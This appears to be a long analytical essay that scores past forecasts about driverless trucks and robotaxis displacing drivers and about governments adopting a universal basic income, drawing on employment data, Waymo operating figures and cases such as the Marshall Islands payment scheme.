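| Taxis and chauffeured cars | 181,000 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
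| City and intercity buses | 169,000 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |

The economists did not count any new jobs that the vehicles might create, and they warned that the changes could take "years or decades".

Heavy trucks account for more than half of the total, and other writers used an even larger number for truckers. In a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel explains that some estimates counted about three million jobs, the total for a broad category that also includes delivery drivers and people who sell goods from their vehicles. Only 1.7 million of those jobs were in heavy trucks, and some of these, such as driving a cement truck, don't involve the long highway routes that suit automation best.

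The sociologist Steve Viscelli studied long-distance trucking separately and estimated in *Driverless?* (2018) that autonomous trucks could replace up to 294,000 long-distance drivers, about a tenth of the three million. He didn't say when, as CCJ pointed out in *Report says self-driving tech could impact best-paying driver jobs*. Putting his figure in the first row of the White House table would reduce the total to between 1.1 and 1.7 million. His estimate would be too low if trucks could also handle city streets and loading docks, but it matches developers' proposals at the time to automate highway driving and leave the rest to people.

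In 2017, Goldman Sachs economists expected losses from driverless vehicles to peak at about 25,000 driving jobs a month, or 300,000 a year. FreightWaves' *Beyond the headlines* quotes them as placing that peak "about 25 years from now", or around 2042. Many people probably never heard that date. CBS News' *How Self-Driving Technology Could Cost Jobs* reported the monthly figure alongside a prediction that trucks might have nobody behind the wheel "in the near future". FreightWaves also mentions a much faster forecast by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, that self-driving trucks could eliminate 70 per cent of truck-driving jobs by 2030.

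### Robotaxis and driverless trucks in 2026

Robotaxis are now an ordinary commercial service in parts of the United States. The largest operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September had brought Waymo to 14 cities. Bloomberg estimates that its fleet has more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, with smaller numbers elsewhere (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

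Waymo's whole fleet is about 4,000 cars, roughly double the estimates for August 2025. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites people familiar with the company's plans, who say it wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo's service area is growing too. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion in October that took about a week.

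California's regulator publishes the most detailed figures on how people use the service. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. In China, the technology company Baidu had already given 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025.

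Waymo's safety record is good. It reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026 (6.0 per million miles), down from 291 the quarter before. This rate isn't comparable with police statistics on human drivers, because the regulator counts any contact, however slight. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers published a like-for-like comparison covering 56.7 million miles, and found about 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. They had an obvious interest in the result, and the comparison left out freeways, but the gap is large enough that Waymo's cars very likely have some real safety advantage on city streets.

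Tesla has moved more slowly. In July 2026 Brooks still refused to count its robotaxis as driverless, because each had a Tesla employee in a front seat or in a car following it. The coast-to-coast trip more or less happened, eight years late. On the last day of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, finished a drive from Los Angeles to South Carolina and said he never had to take over, though he sat at the wheel throughout and plugged the car in himself.

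Driverless trucks were expected to come first because, as the *Los Angeles Times* article explained, trucks spend most of their time on highways, "the easiest roads to navigate without human intervention". There was some evidence for this in 2016. The Richmond Fed described a demonstration that October in which a truck drove 120 miles with its driver in the back of the cab. Otto, the company that ran the demonstration, belonged to Uber, which stopped developing driverless trucks in 2018. Waymo shelved its truck programme in 2023.

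Another company, Aurora, began running trucks commercially with nobody in the cab only in May 2025, on a route between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks, the trucks' manufacturer asked for an observer in the driver's seat, and Aurora agreed. Robotaxis had been carrying the public on city streets since 2020.

Highways have fewer surprises than city streets, but mistakes there are much more dangerous. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation on a city street can usually stop, while an 80,000-pound truck that stops in a fast lane may cause a fatal crash. Waymo's experience supports this explanation. It took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and didn't start returning to them until the end of July, but it kept operating on ordinary streets.

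### Drivers' jobs since 2014

Employment of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.63 million in May 2014 to 2.07 million in May 2024, according to the Bureau's survey of employers. Between 2015 and 2024 it grew by about 23 per cent, roughly twice as fast as total US employment. Payrolls in the trucking industry have slipped since 2022, but freight was in a long slump, and there were far too few driverless trucks to have caused the decline in payrolls.

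Unlike the number of radiologists, these totals should fall quickly if demand for drivers falls. New truckers train in weeks, and FreightWaves reported in 2017 that annual turnover was close to 100 per cent. A haulage company that needed fewer drivers could stop replacing those who left.

Taxi and ride-hail drivers are harder to count, because most are self-employed and many work part time. The Bureau's count of taxi drivers and chauffeurs, which includes some of the self-employed, rose from about 234,000 in 2014 to 370,000 in 2018. Lyft said that more than 1.1 million people had driven for it in the last three months of 2018, three times what the White House had estimated for Lyft and Uber together in 2015. Ride-hailing companies were recruiting drivers in large numbers in the years when Zimmer expected driverless cars to take over.

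Waymo is still too small to have reversed that nationally. In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California. If a full-time driver gives two rides an hour for forty hours a week, that equals the work of about 4,500 drivers, or less than 1 per cent of the 545,000 taxi and ride-hail drivers in the White House table. But the rides are concentrated in a few cities, so drivers in San Francisco may well have lost income already without it showing in national figures.

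### From a working vehicle to a replaced driver

To replace a driver, a vehicle has to handle situations that come up once in thousands of trips, which a single demonstration trip is unlikely to include. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes one outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet on a steep, narrow street, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, apparently without noticing the man unloading it. Each time, Brooks walked toward the car to make it back up. A human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

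In many such cases, a Waymo car sends a request to a remote worker, who doesn't steer but can tell it to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way. The California filings list 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter, or one for every 200 miles and four for every hundred rides. That is far less often than every few miles, which is what people believed, Brooks wrote in January 2026. The filings may leave out requests that staff answer before the car has to stop, so the true number could be higher.

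At that rate, few staff are needed on ordinary days. The filings imply about 1,760 stops a day across California. If each takes two minutes, that is 59 hours of work, which eight people could do in a normal shift. But the cars can all need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in one day and often sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. An operator therefore has to employ enough people for its worst hour or make the cars less dependent on them. Waymo said it would do the latter.

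Waymo's driverless cars still need people to do small jobs that a taxi driver would do. The company pays gig workers about $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open, and it needs staff to clean and charge the cars. It also pays for the miles its cars drive without passengers, which made up 47.9 per cent of its California miles in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before. Human ride-hail drivers also drive many miles without passengers, but at their own expense.

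The equipment also has to cost less than the driver. Let $W$ be a driver's yearly pay, $E$ the extra cost of a driverless vehicle, $T$ the number of years it lasts and $S$ the yearly cost of support. The yearly gain from removing the driver is

$$G = W - \frac{E}{T} - S.$$

American truckers earned about $42,500 on average in 2016. As an illustration, if self-driving equipment cost $150,000, lasted five years and needed $12,500 a year in support, replacing the driver would save nothing. This helps to explain why Otto's co-founder Lior Ron talked so much about trucks that could "move 24/7". US law limits a trucker to eleven hours of driving before a long rest, so a driverless truck could earn nearly twice as much if the haulage company could find enough freight to fill it.

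Regulation slowed trucks in particular. In 2017 the head of Starsky Robotics, a start-up that planned to steer trucks remotely on local roads and closed in 2020, told FreightWaves that only two states allowed it to test. California still barred heavy driverless trucks in 2025. Even minor rules can cause delays. When a truck breaks down, federal law requires somebody to set out warning triangles on the road, which is impossible if the cab is empty. The regulator refused Aurora an exemption in December 2024 and did not allow flashing lights instead until October 2025, when it granted a temporary waiver.

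Besides driving on highways, truckers load and unload, refuel, handle paperwork and find their way through towns and ports. Scott Spindola, the driver the *Los Angeles Times* interviewed, had just spent 20 minutes manoeuvring between stacks of containers to pick up a load. Ron answered that local drivers would work like tugboats, bringing trucks to and from the highway. That would still eliminate long-distance jobs, but it would create local ones. The company would also need to build transfer yards and pay for an extra handover at each end.

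### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks (2018) based *My Dated Predictions* on the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. In his 2022 scorecard, he wrote that he had been responding partly to fears that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear, but his predictions include none about trucks or drivers' jobs.

Brooks recalls hearing a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. Twenty years later, a race organised by the US military's research agency persuaded many people that such cars might be practical, and in 2012 he rode in one of Google's prototypes on a Californian highway. He knew in 2018 that the technology had taken three decades to get this far, so he had good reason to doubt that it would take over the taxi business in three more years.

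Brooks was clearly right in his disagreement with the executives. His January 2026 scorecard charts twenty industry predictions about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by then, and by his reading none had come true. He was also right that driverless taxis would not reach ten US cities before 2025, and that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. Nobody has built such a lane since, so the second forecast is weak evidence of how good his timing was.

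Brooks forecast that no major US city would have even a restricted driverless taxi service before 2021. Waymo opened one to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, so the forecast held only narrowly, and only if suburbs don't count as a major city.

He plainly underestimated how soon driverless taxis, the most important service, would arrive. In 2018 he predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area. By January 2025 he had conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he predicted. But he doesn't count his prediction as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo sometimes drops him away from his door.

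His first objection has some force, since in 2018 people expected the cars to manage without help. But the engineering standard that defines level 4 has explicitly allowed remote advice since 2021, as long as nobody drives the car remotely. The California figures also suggest that about 96% of rides involve no stop for remote help. If the other 4% disqualify the whole service, it is hard to see what evidence could have proved Brooks wrong before 2032. Under the rule used to mark down Musk and Zimmer, this forecast is "too late".

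He has also underestimated Waymo more recently. In January 2026 he thought it had a good chance of reaching ten cities during the year, and it had 14 by September. He also noted that it had made no promises about cities with heavy snow, and it has since opened in Denver. His forecast that fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would have driverless taxis before 2028 still looks fairly safe, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027. But if it really has 20,000 cars by then, the result could be closer than he expects.

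Brooks was sometimes too optimistic. He predicted that by 2031 a major city would ban human drivers and parking from a sizeable area to make room for driverless cars. In July 2026 he wrote that no city except perhaps Singapore had given this any thought.

### Verdicts

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: complete autonomy | End of 2017 | Too soon |
| Musk: coast to coast without a touch | End of 2017 | Too soon |
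| Ford: high-volume driverless vehicle | 2021 | Failed |
| Zimmer: most Lyft rides autonomous | September 2021 | Failed |
| Zimmer: car ownership all but over in big cities | 2025 | Failed |
| *Los Angeles Times* text: driverless trucks on US roads | September 2026 | Met |
| *Los Angeles Times* headline: 1.7 million truckers replaced | September 2026 | Failed |
| White House: 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs threatened or altered | None | Unscorable |
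| International Transport Forum: 70 per cent of truck-driving jobs | 2030 | Open |
| Goldman Sachs: losses peak at 300,000 a year | About 2042 | Open |
| Brooks: no unrestricted pick-up and drop-off | Before 2032 | Too late |
| Brooks: fewer than 50 big cities | Before 2028 | Open |

Ford's forecast was about its own product, so it counts as an outright failure. Ford and its partner Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving venture, in 2022. Zimmer's forecast is a closer call, since robotaxis are spreading. But Lyft, which sold its self-driving division in 2021, gave about 828 million rides in 2024. A full year at the level of Waymo's record month in California would come to only 2 per cent of that, so it is not clear that robotaxis are on their way to providing a majority of rides.

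The Transport Forum's forecast has four years left. For it to come true, the industry would now have to shed most of its drivers faster than anyone is building driverless trucks to replace them. Goldman's forecast has sixteen years left. Goldman's economists assumed that driverless vehicles would enter the stock of vehicles slowly, as they have so far, and the employment figures to date are consistent with their forecast.

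## Forecasts that countries would adopt a basic income

Some people who expected machines to take over driving and office work also expected governments to start paying everyone an income. They reasoned that machines would displace workers, the public would demand support, and legislators would provide it. The policy forecast therefore depended on both an employment forecast and a political one being right. Technology executives, who had no particular expertise in politics, made the most widely reported of these forecasts.

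### "Will happen" and "should happen"

In January 2016 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, offered to fund a five-year study of giving people enough money to live on with no conditions. In his post *Basic Income*, Altman (2016) was "fairly confident" that at some point "we're going to see some version of this at a national scale", as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created massive new wealth. He gave no date for this forecast. He also wrote that in 50 years it would seem ridiculous to have used the fear of hunger to motivate people. The news site Inverse presented this moral judgement as a prediction that everyone would have a basic income in 50 years.

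Elon Musk was less definite. In a CNBC interview that November, he said there was "a pretty good chance" of a universal basic income "or something like that, due to automation". *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income* (Morris, 2016) reported only the "pretty good chance". BIEN (2016), a network of basic income researchers and campaigners, also reported that Musk saw no obvious alternative. Musk added, "I think that is what would happen." His argument depended on there being no alternatives, but governments had several, including longer unemployment benefits, wage subsidies, early retirement and means-tested aid.

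Two other prominent Americans forecast heavy job losses and proposed a basic income, but did not predict that the country would adopt one. Andy Stern, a former head of the Service Employees International Union, published a plan in 2016 to pay $12,000 a year to every adult citizen aged 18 to 64. According to the think tank Third Way, he also guaranteed older people at least that much in Social Security, the public pension, and suggested funding the plan partly with taxes on consumption and financial transactions. The entrepreneur Andrew Yang ran for president in 2020 on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, and left the race that February without winning a delegate.

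The only forecast with a short deadline came from India. In January 2017 the government devoted a chapter of its annual Economic Survey to basic income, which it called "a radical option". The economist Jean Drèze pointed out in *The tale and maths of universal basic income* that the Survey had proposed no specific plan, contrary to some media reports. He thought the idea's time would come but was "still quite distant" in India. A year later the government's chief economic adviser, Arvind Subramanian, offered reporters a bet that at least one or two states would introduce a basic income within two years, according to an agency report carried by The Quint.

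Economists in the United States were mostly hostile, but few made forecasts. In June 2016 the University of Chicago's Kent A. Clark Center asked leading economists whether it would be better than the status quo to give every citizen over 21 $13,000 a year and pay for it by abolishing all other transfers, including Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Only 2 per cent agreed and 58 per cent disagreed. The center did not ask whether the plan would be adopted. BIEN (2016) fairly objected that many of the economists disliked this particular plan and not basic income as such. Eric Maskin of Harvard, for instance, thought a minimum income made sense but not at the expense of Social Security and Medicare.

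One of the economists, Richard Thaler of Chicago, did make a forecast when he called it a dumb question because "We are not going to eliminate Social Security and Medicare etc." BIEN (2016) reported that Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economic adviser, rejected basic income at a White House workshop the following week. Furman argued that policy should help people stay in work rather than assume they couldn't, so he also disputed the employment forecast behind the idea.

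### Switzerland and India

On 5 June 2016, 77 per cent of voters in a Swiss referendum rejected a national basic income. The proposed constitutional amendment named no amount, though campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults. A month after the vote, The Fiscal Times' *Could we solve poverty and income inequality* mentioned the defeat and reported that Ontario was about to launch a pilot and that Finland was considering the idea. Both ran trials, which the next section covers, but neither adopted a permanent scheme.

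No Indian state had a universal basic income by January 2020, so Subramanian would have lost his bet, though he might have won on a much looser definition. Telangana began paying farmland owners by the acre in 2018, and Odisha started a scheme for small farmers and landless farm workers soon afterwards. Neither state paid everyone, and Telangana paid larger landowners more, with no cap on acreage.

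The proposed plan also kept shrinking. The Survey had considered paying about three-quarters of the population, which BIEN noted was already short of the usual definition of a basic income. In late 2018 Subramanian, by then out of office, predicted that basic income would soon be in every party's manifesto, according to BloombergQuint's *Arvind Subramanian Predicts Universal Basic Income Will Figure In Poll Manifestos*. The next month he and his co-authors proposed a payment for rural households only, excluding the better-off. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) called this a "tantalizing blueprint" but warned that India's public finances were weak and that neither main party had worked out how to run such a scheme. In the 2019 election the Congress party promised cash to the poorest fifth of families and lost, while the governing party paid small sums to farmers.

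Cash payments have since spread in India, where about a dozen states now pay women a monthly sum, usually with an income limit. Subramanian was right that states would turn to cash, but the payments do not go to everyone.

### Cash in the pandemic

The pandemic, not AI, caused the mass job loss that the forecasts depended on. Governments responded within weeks by giving people cash. Japan paid 100,000 yen to every resident in 2020. The United States made three payments between spring 2020 and spring 2021, totaling $11,400 for a couple with two young children, with less for people on higher incomes. These were emergency payments with no provision for repeating them, and the case for another round weakened as employment recovered.

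The United States came closest to paying a regular basic income with the expanded child tax credit of 2021. Congress raised the credit to $3,600 a year for each child under six and $3,000 for older children, and dropped the rule that parents needed earnings to receive it in full. From July to December the government paid half of it in monthly instalments, covering about 61 million children. The credit had an income limit, but most American families with children received the payments.

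Congress had enacted the expansion for only one year, and supporters expected that parents would make it politically impossible to end. The House voted to extend it, but every Senate Republican opposed it, so the Democrats needed all fifty of their own votes. Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused, objecting to the cost and to paying parents who did not work. The expansion lapsed at the end of 2021. By the Census Bureau's broader measure, child poverty rose from 5.2 per cent that year to 12.4 per cent in 2022.

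Taiwan has come closer to making emergency cash payments regular. It sent every resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 (a little over $300) in 2025. *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent* (Prochazka, 2026), written by a basic income campaigner, describes a bill for a further NT$10,000 that passed its first reading in May 2026, and another that would make such payments automatic. So far the payments have been universal but not regular, because legislators have to agree on each one.

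### The Marshall Islands

In November 2025 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 43,000 people, began paying every resident citizen around $200 a quarter. The scheme, called Enra, has no means test or work condition, and children receive the same amount as adults. Evans (2026), in *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*, calls it a world first.

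The Marshall Islands government wanted to help people with the cost of living and give them a reason to stay, and was not responding to automation. The population fell by a fifth between 2011 and 2021, largely because Marshallese can live in the United States without a visa. Finance minister David Paul told Evans that, according to the last census, 46 per cent of people worried about where their next meal would come from.

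The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped build under the Compact of Free Association, an agreement that gives it military access to the islands. Under the rules described in the IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), the government may withdraw up to 4 per cent of the relevant account's three-year average value each year and must divide the money equally among eligible citizens. A joint committee has to approve the plan every year, and its American members can effectively veto it.

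Because the total is fixed in advance, each new recipient reduces everyone else's payment. In November 2025 the scheme divided $6.6 million among 33,119 people, or $199 each. By March 2026, 40,610 people had registered, so the same sum came to about $160 each. Johnson (2026) reports that the World Bank then added $1.6 million a quarter to bring the payment back to $200, and that officials began checking travel records to remove anyone who had been abroad for more than 90 days. In August 40,714 people received $215.85 each, the largest payment so far (*Enra payment distributed*, Marshall Islands Journal). *Trust Fund Committee Approves Fiscal Year 2027 Individual Support Distribution* (Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of the Marshall Islands, 2026) puts the amount for recipients in the coming year at $32 million, enough for about $196 each per quarter if their number stays the same.

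The IMF wants the government to replace the scheme with one aimed at the poor as soon as possible. The scheme was budgeted to cost 8.1 per cent of GDP in its first year, money that the country could otherwise spend on schools, clinics or protection against rising seas. The IMF also warned of higher prices and thought some people might become less willing to take low-paid work. It expected such a benefit to be hard to withdraw, even if inflation or poor investment returns eroded the fund.

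The government replied that $800 a year is too little to keep people from working, in a country with more workers than jobs. The payment is about 6 per cent of the average formal wage. Officials also argued that targeting would not save much, presumably because so many citizens are poor. A senator, Kitlang Kabua, wants recipients to meet conditions such as sending their children to school, but Paul answered that these would exclude few people and cost a lot to enforce. His argument is stronger in a small, poor country with little administrative capacity than it would be in Germany or the United States.

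In November 2026 *Beyond Cash*, a post by Nematova and Ryu for the UN Development Programme, called it "still an open question" whether the payments had slowed emigration, and noted that cash alone cannot create jobs or improve public services. President Hilda Heine said at the launch that she hoped the scheme would continue for as long as the trust fund remained strong, Marianas Variety reported in *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’*.

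### How the definition changes the verdict

Whether any country has adopted a basic income depends on what counts as one. Alaska has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend goes to individuals without a means test, but Alaska is a state, not a country, and the dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025, is too small to live on.

Iran came closer to a national scheme. In December 2010 it cut its subsidies for fuel and bread and began paying compensation to more than 70 million people, the great majority of the population. The payment was worth about $45 a month per person, a large sum for poor families. But the government paid it to the head of each household, inflation soon wiped out most of its value, and officials later removed better-off families.

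| What counts as a basic income | First case | Had any country adopted one by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular cash for nearly everyone, paid through households | Iran, 2010 | Yes, before the forecasts |
| Regular cash for every resident citizen as an individual, at any level | Marshall Islands, 2025 | Yes |
| The same, but enough to live on | None | No |
| The same, in response to automation | None | No |

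Altman's post defined a basic income as "enough money to live on", and by that definition no country has adopted one. The historian and advocate Rutger Bregman defined it much more loosely. In an article carried by the World Economic Forum (2018), in which advocates expected the idea to enter mainstream politics that year, he said, "basic income is not one idea. It's a direction of thought". Almost any increase in cash benefits would fit that description, so it can't be used to score a forecast.

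The governments of Alaska, Iran and the Marshall Islands could all fund their schemes without raising income tax, because each already had a source of money, such as oil, cancelled subsidies or an American-backed trust fund. The forecasters of 2016 overlooked this. A forecaster who had asked where payments to everyone already existed, and why, would have looked at small places with such income before looking at rich countries with many robots.

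### Tighter conditions on welfare

Rich countries were adding conditions to their existing benefits while technology executives were forecasting unconditional cash. In July 2025 the United States enacted new work requirements for two of its largest programmes. One was Medicaid, the health insurance for people on low incomes. By January 2027 states must generally require adults covered under Medicaid's 2010s expansion to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. The law exempts some groups, including parents of young children. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of legislation, expected the Medicaid rule to leave about 5 million more people without insurance by 2034.

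The same law extended the work requirement for food assistance to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14. It also raised the child tax credit slightly but did not restore the 2021 reform that had mattered most to poor families, which let parents with little or no income receive the full credit. Several states, including Iowa and Idaho, had already banned their cities from running guaranteed income programmes.

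Germany moved in the same direction, although Germans worry a great deal about automation. On 1 July 2026 it replaced the Bürgergeld, its main benefit for people out of work, with a stricter one. *Bürgergeld-Aus*, a press report (2026), describes labour minister Bärbel Bas, a centre-left Social Democrat, defending the change and promising firm action against abuse.

### Why the expected chain of events did not happen

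The forecasts depended on mass job loss, which US employment records show did not happen outside the pandemic, so their reasoning remains untested under the conditions they described. The closest thing to a test came in spring 2020, and it partly supports them. When millions of people lost their jobs at once, through no fault of their own, a Republican president and a divided Congress sent out cheques with no work condition. The payments ended with the emergency, so they don't show that legislators would make such payments permanent. Job losses from automation would also probably be slower and more uneven than those from a pandemic, which would make it easier for voters to blame the people affected.

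Public support was also weaker than it looked. In a 2018 poll by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48 per cent of Americans favoured a basic income as a way to help people who lose their jobs to AI. Common Dreams (2018), a progressive news site, linked the result to fear of automation. But when the Pew Research Center asked in 2020 about $1,000 a month for all adults, without mentioning AI, 54 per cent were opposed. In 2025 voters in Hamburg rejected a local trial of basic income.

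### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has about 267 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost

$$267 \text{ million} \times \$12{,}000 \approx \$3.2 \text{ trillion a year}.$$

The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025, so the payments would take about three-fifths of its revenue. Including children at the same rate would raise the cost to about $4.1 trillion. In the 2016 poll, Jonathan Levin of Stanford put the cost of the $13,000 plan at about $3 trillion, equal to all federal tax revenue at the time, and asked how the government would then pay for national defence.

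Supporters reply that this gross figure overstates the burden, because many people would pay for their own basic income through higher taxes. That is correct, and one can work out by how much. Suppose the government funds the whole scheme with a flat extra tax on the roughly $15 trillion of income that Americans report on their tax returns each year. The tax rate $t$ would have to be

$$t = \frac{3.2}{15} \approx 21\%.$$

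Someone with a taxed income of $56,000 would pay about $12,000 and get $12,000 back. Someone on $28,000 would gain about $6,000 a year, while someone on $112,000 would lose about $12,000. The net transfer from richer to poorer people would therefore be much smaller than $3.2 trillion. But everyone who earns would lose 21 cents of each extra dollar on top of existing taxes, and the rate would have to be higher if people responded by working less or reporting less income.

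Borrowing the money would only postpone the tax. *Universal Basic Income Could Grow the U.S. Economy by an Extra 12.5%* (Morris, 2017) reported an estimate by the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute that a debt-funded payment of $1,000 a month would make the economy grow by an extra 12.56 per cent over eight years. The estimated gain fell to 2.62 per cent if taxes funded the payment, so most of it came from the borrowing. At $3 trillion a year, eight years of payments would have added $24 trillion to a federal debt that stood at about $20 trillion in 2017.

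The remaining option is to abolish other benefits, as the plan in the Chicago poll would have done. The average retired worker now gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security, and a basic income of $1,000 would replace only half of that. Older Americans vote in large numbers, which is why Thaler could be so sure.

### The lack of a coalition

Supporters of basic income on the left and the right wanted different things, although many people in 2016 took the support from both sides as a sign that it could pass. According to Third Way, conservatives defend it as a way to replace an inefficient welfare state and save the cost of running many separate programmes. Stern, by contrast, would have kept Social Security and raised new taxes. A basic income loses conservative support if it is added to existing programmes and left-wing support if it replaces them. Yang proposed a compromise that would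 let people choose between his payment and some of their current benefits, while raising money through a new consumption tax.

Pranab Bardhan, an economist who thinks basic income is more promising for poor countries, faced the same trade-off. According to BIEN's *Response*, he calculated that $10,000 per adult would use up nearly all US federal tax revenue under the current system. BIEN complained that he called a payment reasonable but also too limited to replace other programmes, in which case it would do little to reduce bureaucracy. Both descriptions can be true, and together they explain why a compromise is hard to find.

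The failure to extend the 2021 expansion of the child tax credit shows how little political room there was for a basic income. The extension would have cost roughly $100 billion a year, about a thirtieth of the cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month. The money went to parents, a popular group, and the credit's supporters controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, but they fell one vote short. Anyone forecasting a full basic income had to explain how a far more expensive measure would pass.

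### The revival of 2026

The idea of a basic income returned as AI improved, but some of its best-known supporters had changed their minds. Asia Business Daily reported that Altman, now head of OpenAI, told *The Atlantic* on 30 April 2026 that he believed in basic income less strongly than he once had. He doubts that a fixed cash payment would be enough to address inequality. Knight (2026) explains in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Altman now prefers to give people a stake in AI itself, through public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share of computing power. An OpenAI policy paper published that month also suggested public wealth funds, along with shorter working weeks (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in the debate, since a plan to share the wealth makes building the technology easier to defend.

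Musk, by contrast, now promises a "universal high income". He predicts that work will be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in as little as 10, and that nobody will need to save because there will be no poverty. His deadline makes the claim about work easier to check than his 2016 remark, but he has said little about who would pay the income or how much it would be.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more careful in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale, a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He named basic income as one option, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. Before that point, he would collect better data, insure workers against falls in pay and reward employers who avoid layoffs. Anthropic's accompanying framework prioritises better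 unemployment insurance at 10 per cent unemployment, and mentions basic income only for unprecedented levels of unemployment.

Amodei's argument is conditional, so unemployment of 4 per cent does not prove it wrong. It also depends on growth, because a basic income of $1,000 a month would take about four-fifths of the roughly $4 trillion that US companies make in pre-tax profits each year. He expects AI to make the economy grow fast enough to create a much larger tax base. If it does, the cost calculation above will be out of date, and people will argue instead about who gets the new wealth.

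In *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026), the economist Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania argues that unconditional payments would help young people, who often lack the work record they need to claim unemployment insurance. But she worries that people who have become rich from AI will ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. President Trump said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, without saying what form this would take (Fortune, 2026).

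A few ministers have also taken up the idea. In January 2026 Britain's investment minister, Lord Stockwood, told the *Financial Times* that workers in industries hit by AI might need "some sort of UBI" along with retraining. He had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to fund it. Support limited to those industries would not be universal, so he may have meant something narrower.

In Germany, digital minister Karsten Wildberger suggested that an unconditional basic income could cushion the disruption from AI, and he was still considering the idea in October, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026). *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz, long wary of basic income, now thinks the question deserves serious consideration. The head of Germany's employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over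 15 years and perhaps create as many, which would be a difficult adjustment but not the end of paid work. The German government tightened unemployment benefits in July, which is better evidence of its policy than its ministers' interviews.

### Verdicts

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: some version on a national scale | None | Unscorable |
| Altman as Inverse reported him: everyone has one in 50 years | 2066 | Open |
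| Musk: "a pretty good chance" of a basic income | None | Unscorable |
| Subramanian: one or two Indian states | January 2020 | Failed |
| Drèze: still a distant prospect in India | None | Met so far |
| Thaler: no abolition of Social Security and Medicare | None | Met so far |
| Musk: work is optional | Mid-2040s | Open |

The Marshall Islands now has some version of a basic income on a national scale, so a generous grader could mark Altman's forecast as met. That would give him too much credit, because $800 a year falls far short of his own definition, and the government introduced the program in response to food prices and emigration, not the loss of jobs to technology that he had predicted.

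Thaler and Drèze, the two sceptics, also gave no dates, and both predicted only that something would not happen soon, which is usually the safer prediction. Thaler's forecast was especially easy, because no American government has come close to abolishing Social Security. Drèze deserves more credit, because he wrote when the Indian government's own adviser was enthusiastic about a basic income. A year later, that adviser offered to bet that a state would adopt one by 2020.

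## What basic income trials were expected to show and what they found

From 2017, several governments and charities tested how people behave when they receive a basic income. Most ran guaranteed income trials, which make time-limited payments to a selected group, usually people on low incomes. Supporters and critics had argued for years about what recipients would do, so the results can be used to check both sides' predictions.

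### What each side expected

Supporters expected recipients to keep working and to become healthier, better trained and more likely to start businesses. They argued that someone with a steady income could wait for a suitable job, pay for childcare or finish a course. When Sam Altman offered to fund a study in 2016, he asked whether recipients would play video games or create new things, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received.

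Critics expected many people to stop working. Their best evidence came from American experiments in the 1970s with a negative income tax, a guaranteed sum that shrinks as the recipient earns more. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) reports that participants worked less, and that women cut back more than men. But under a negative income tax, recipients can afford to work less and also keep less of each extra dollar they earn. A basic income has only the first effect, at least until taxes rise to fund it, so one would expect it to reduce work less.

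Finland's government hoped its basic income trial would raise employment. *First results from the Finnish basic income experiment* (Kangas, 2019) describes the trial's main aim as finding out whether a basic income would increase participation in the labour market and reduce bureaucracy. Unemployed Finns lose benefits when they start earning, and the government wanted to see whether more of them would take jobs if they could keep those benefits.

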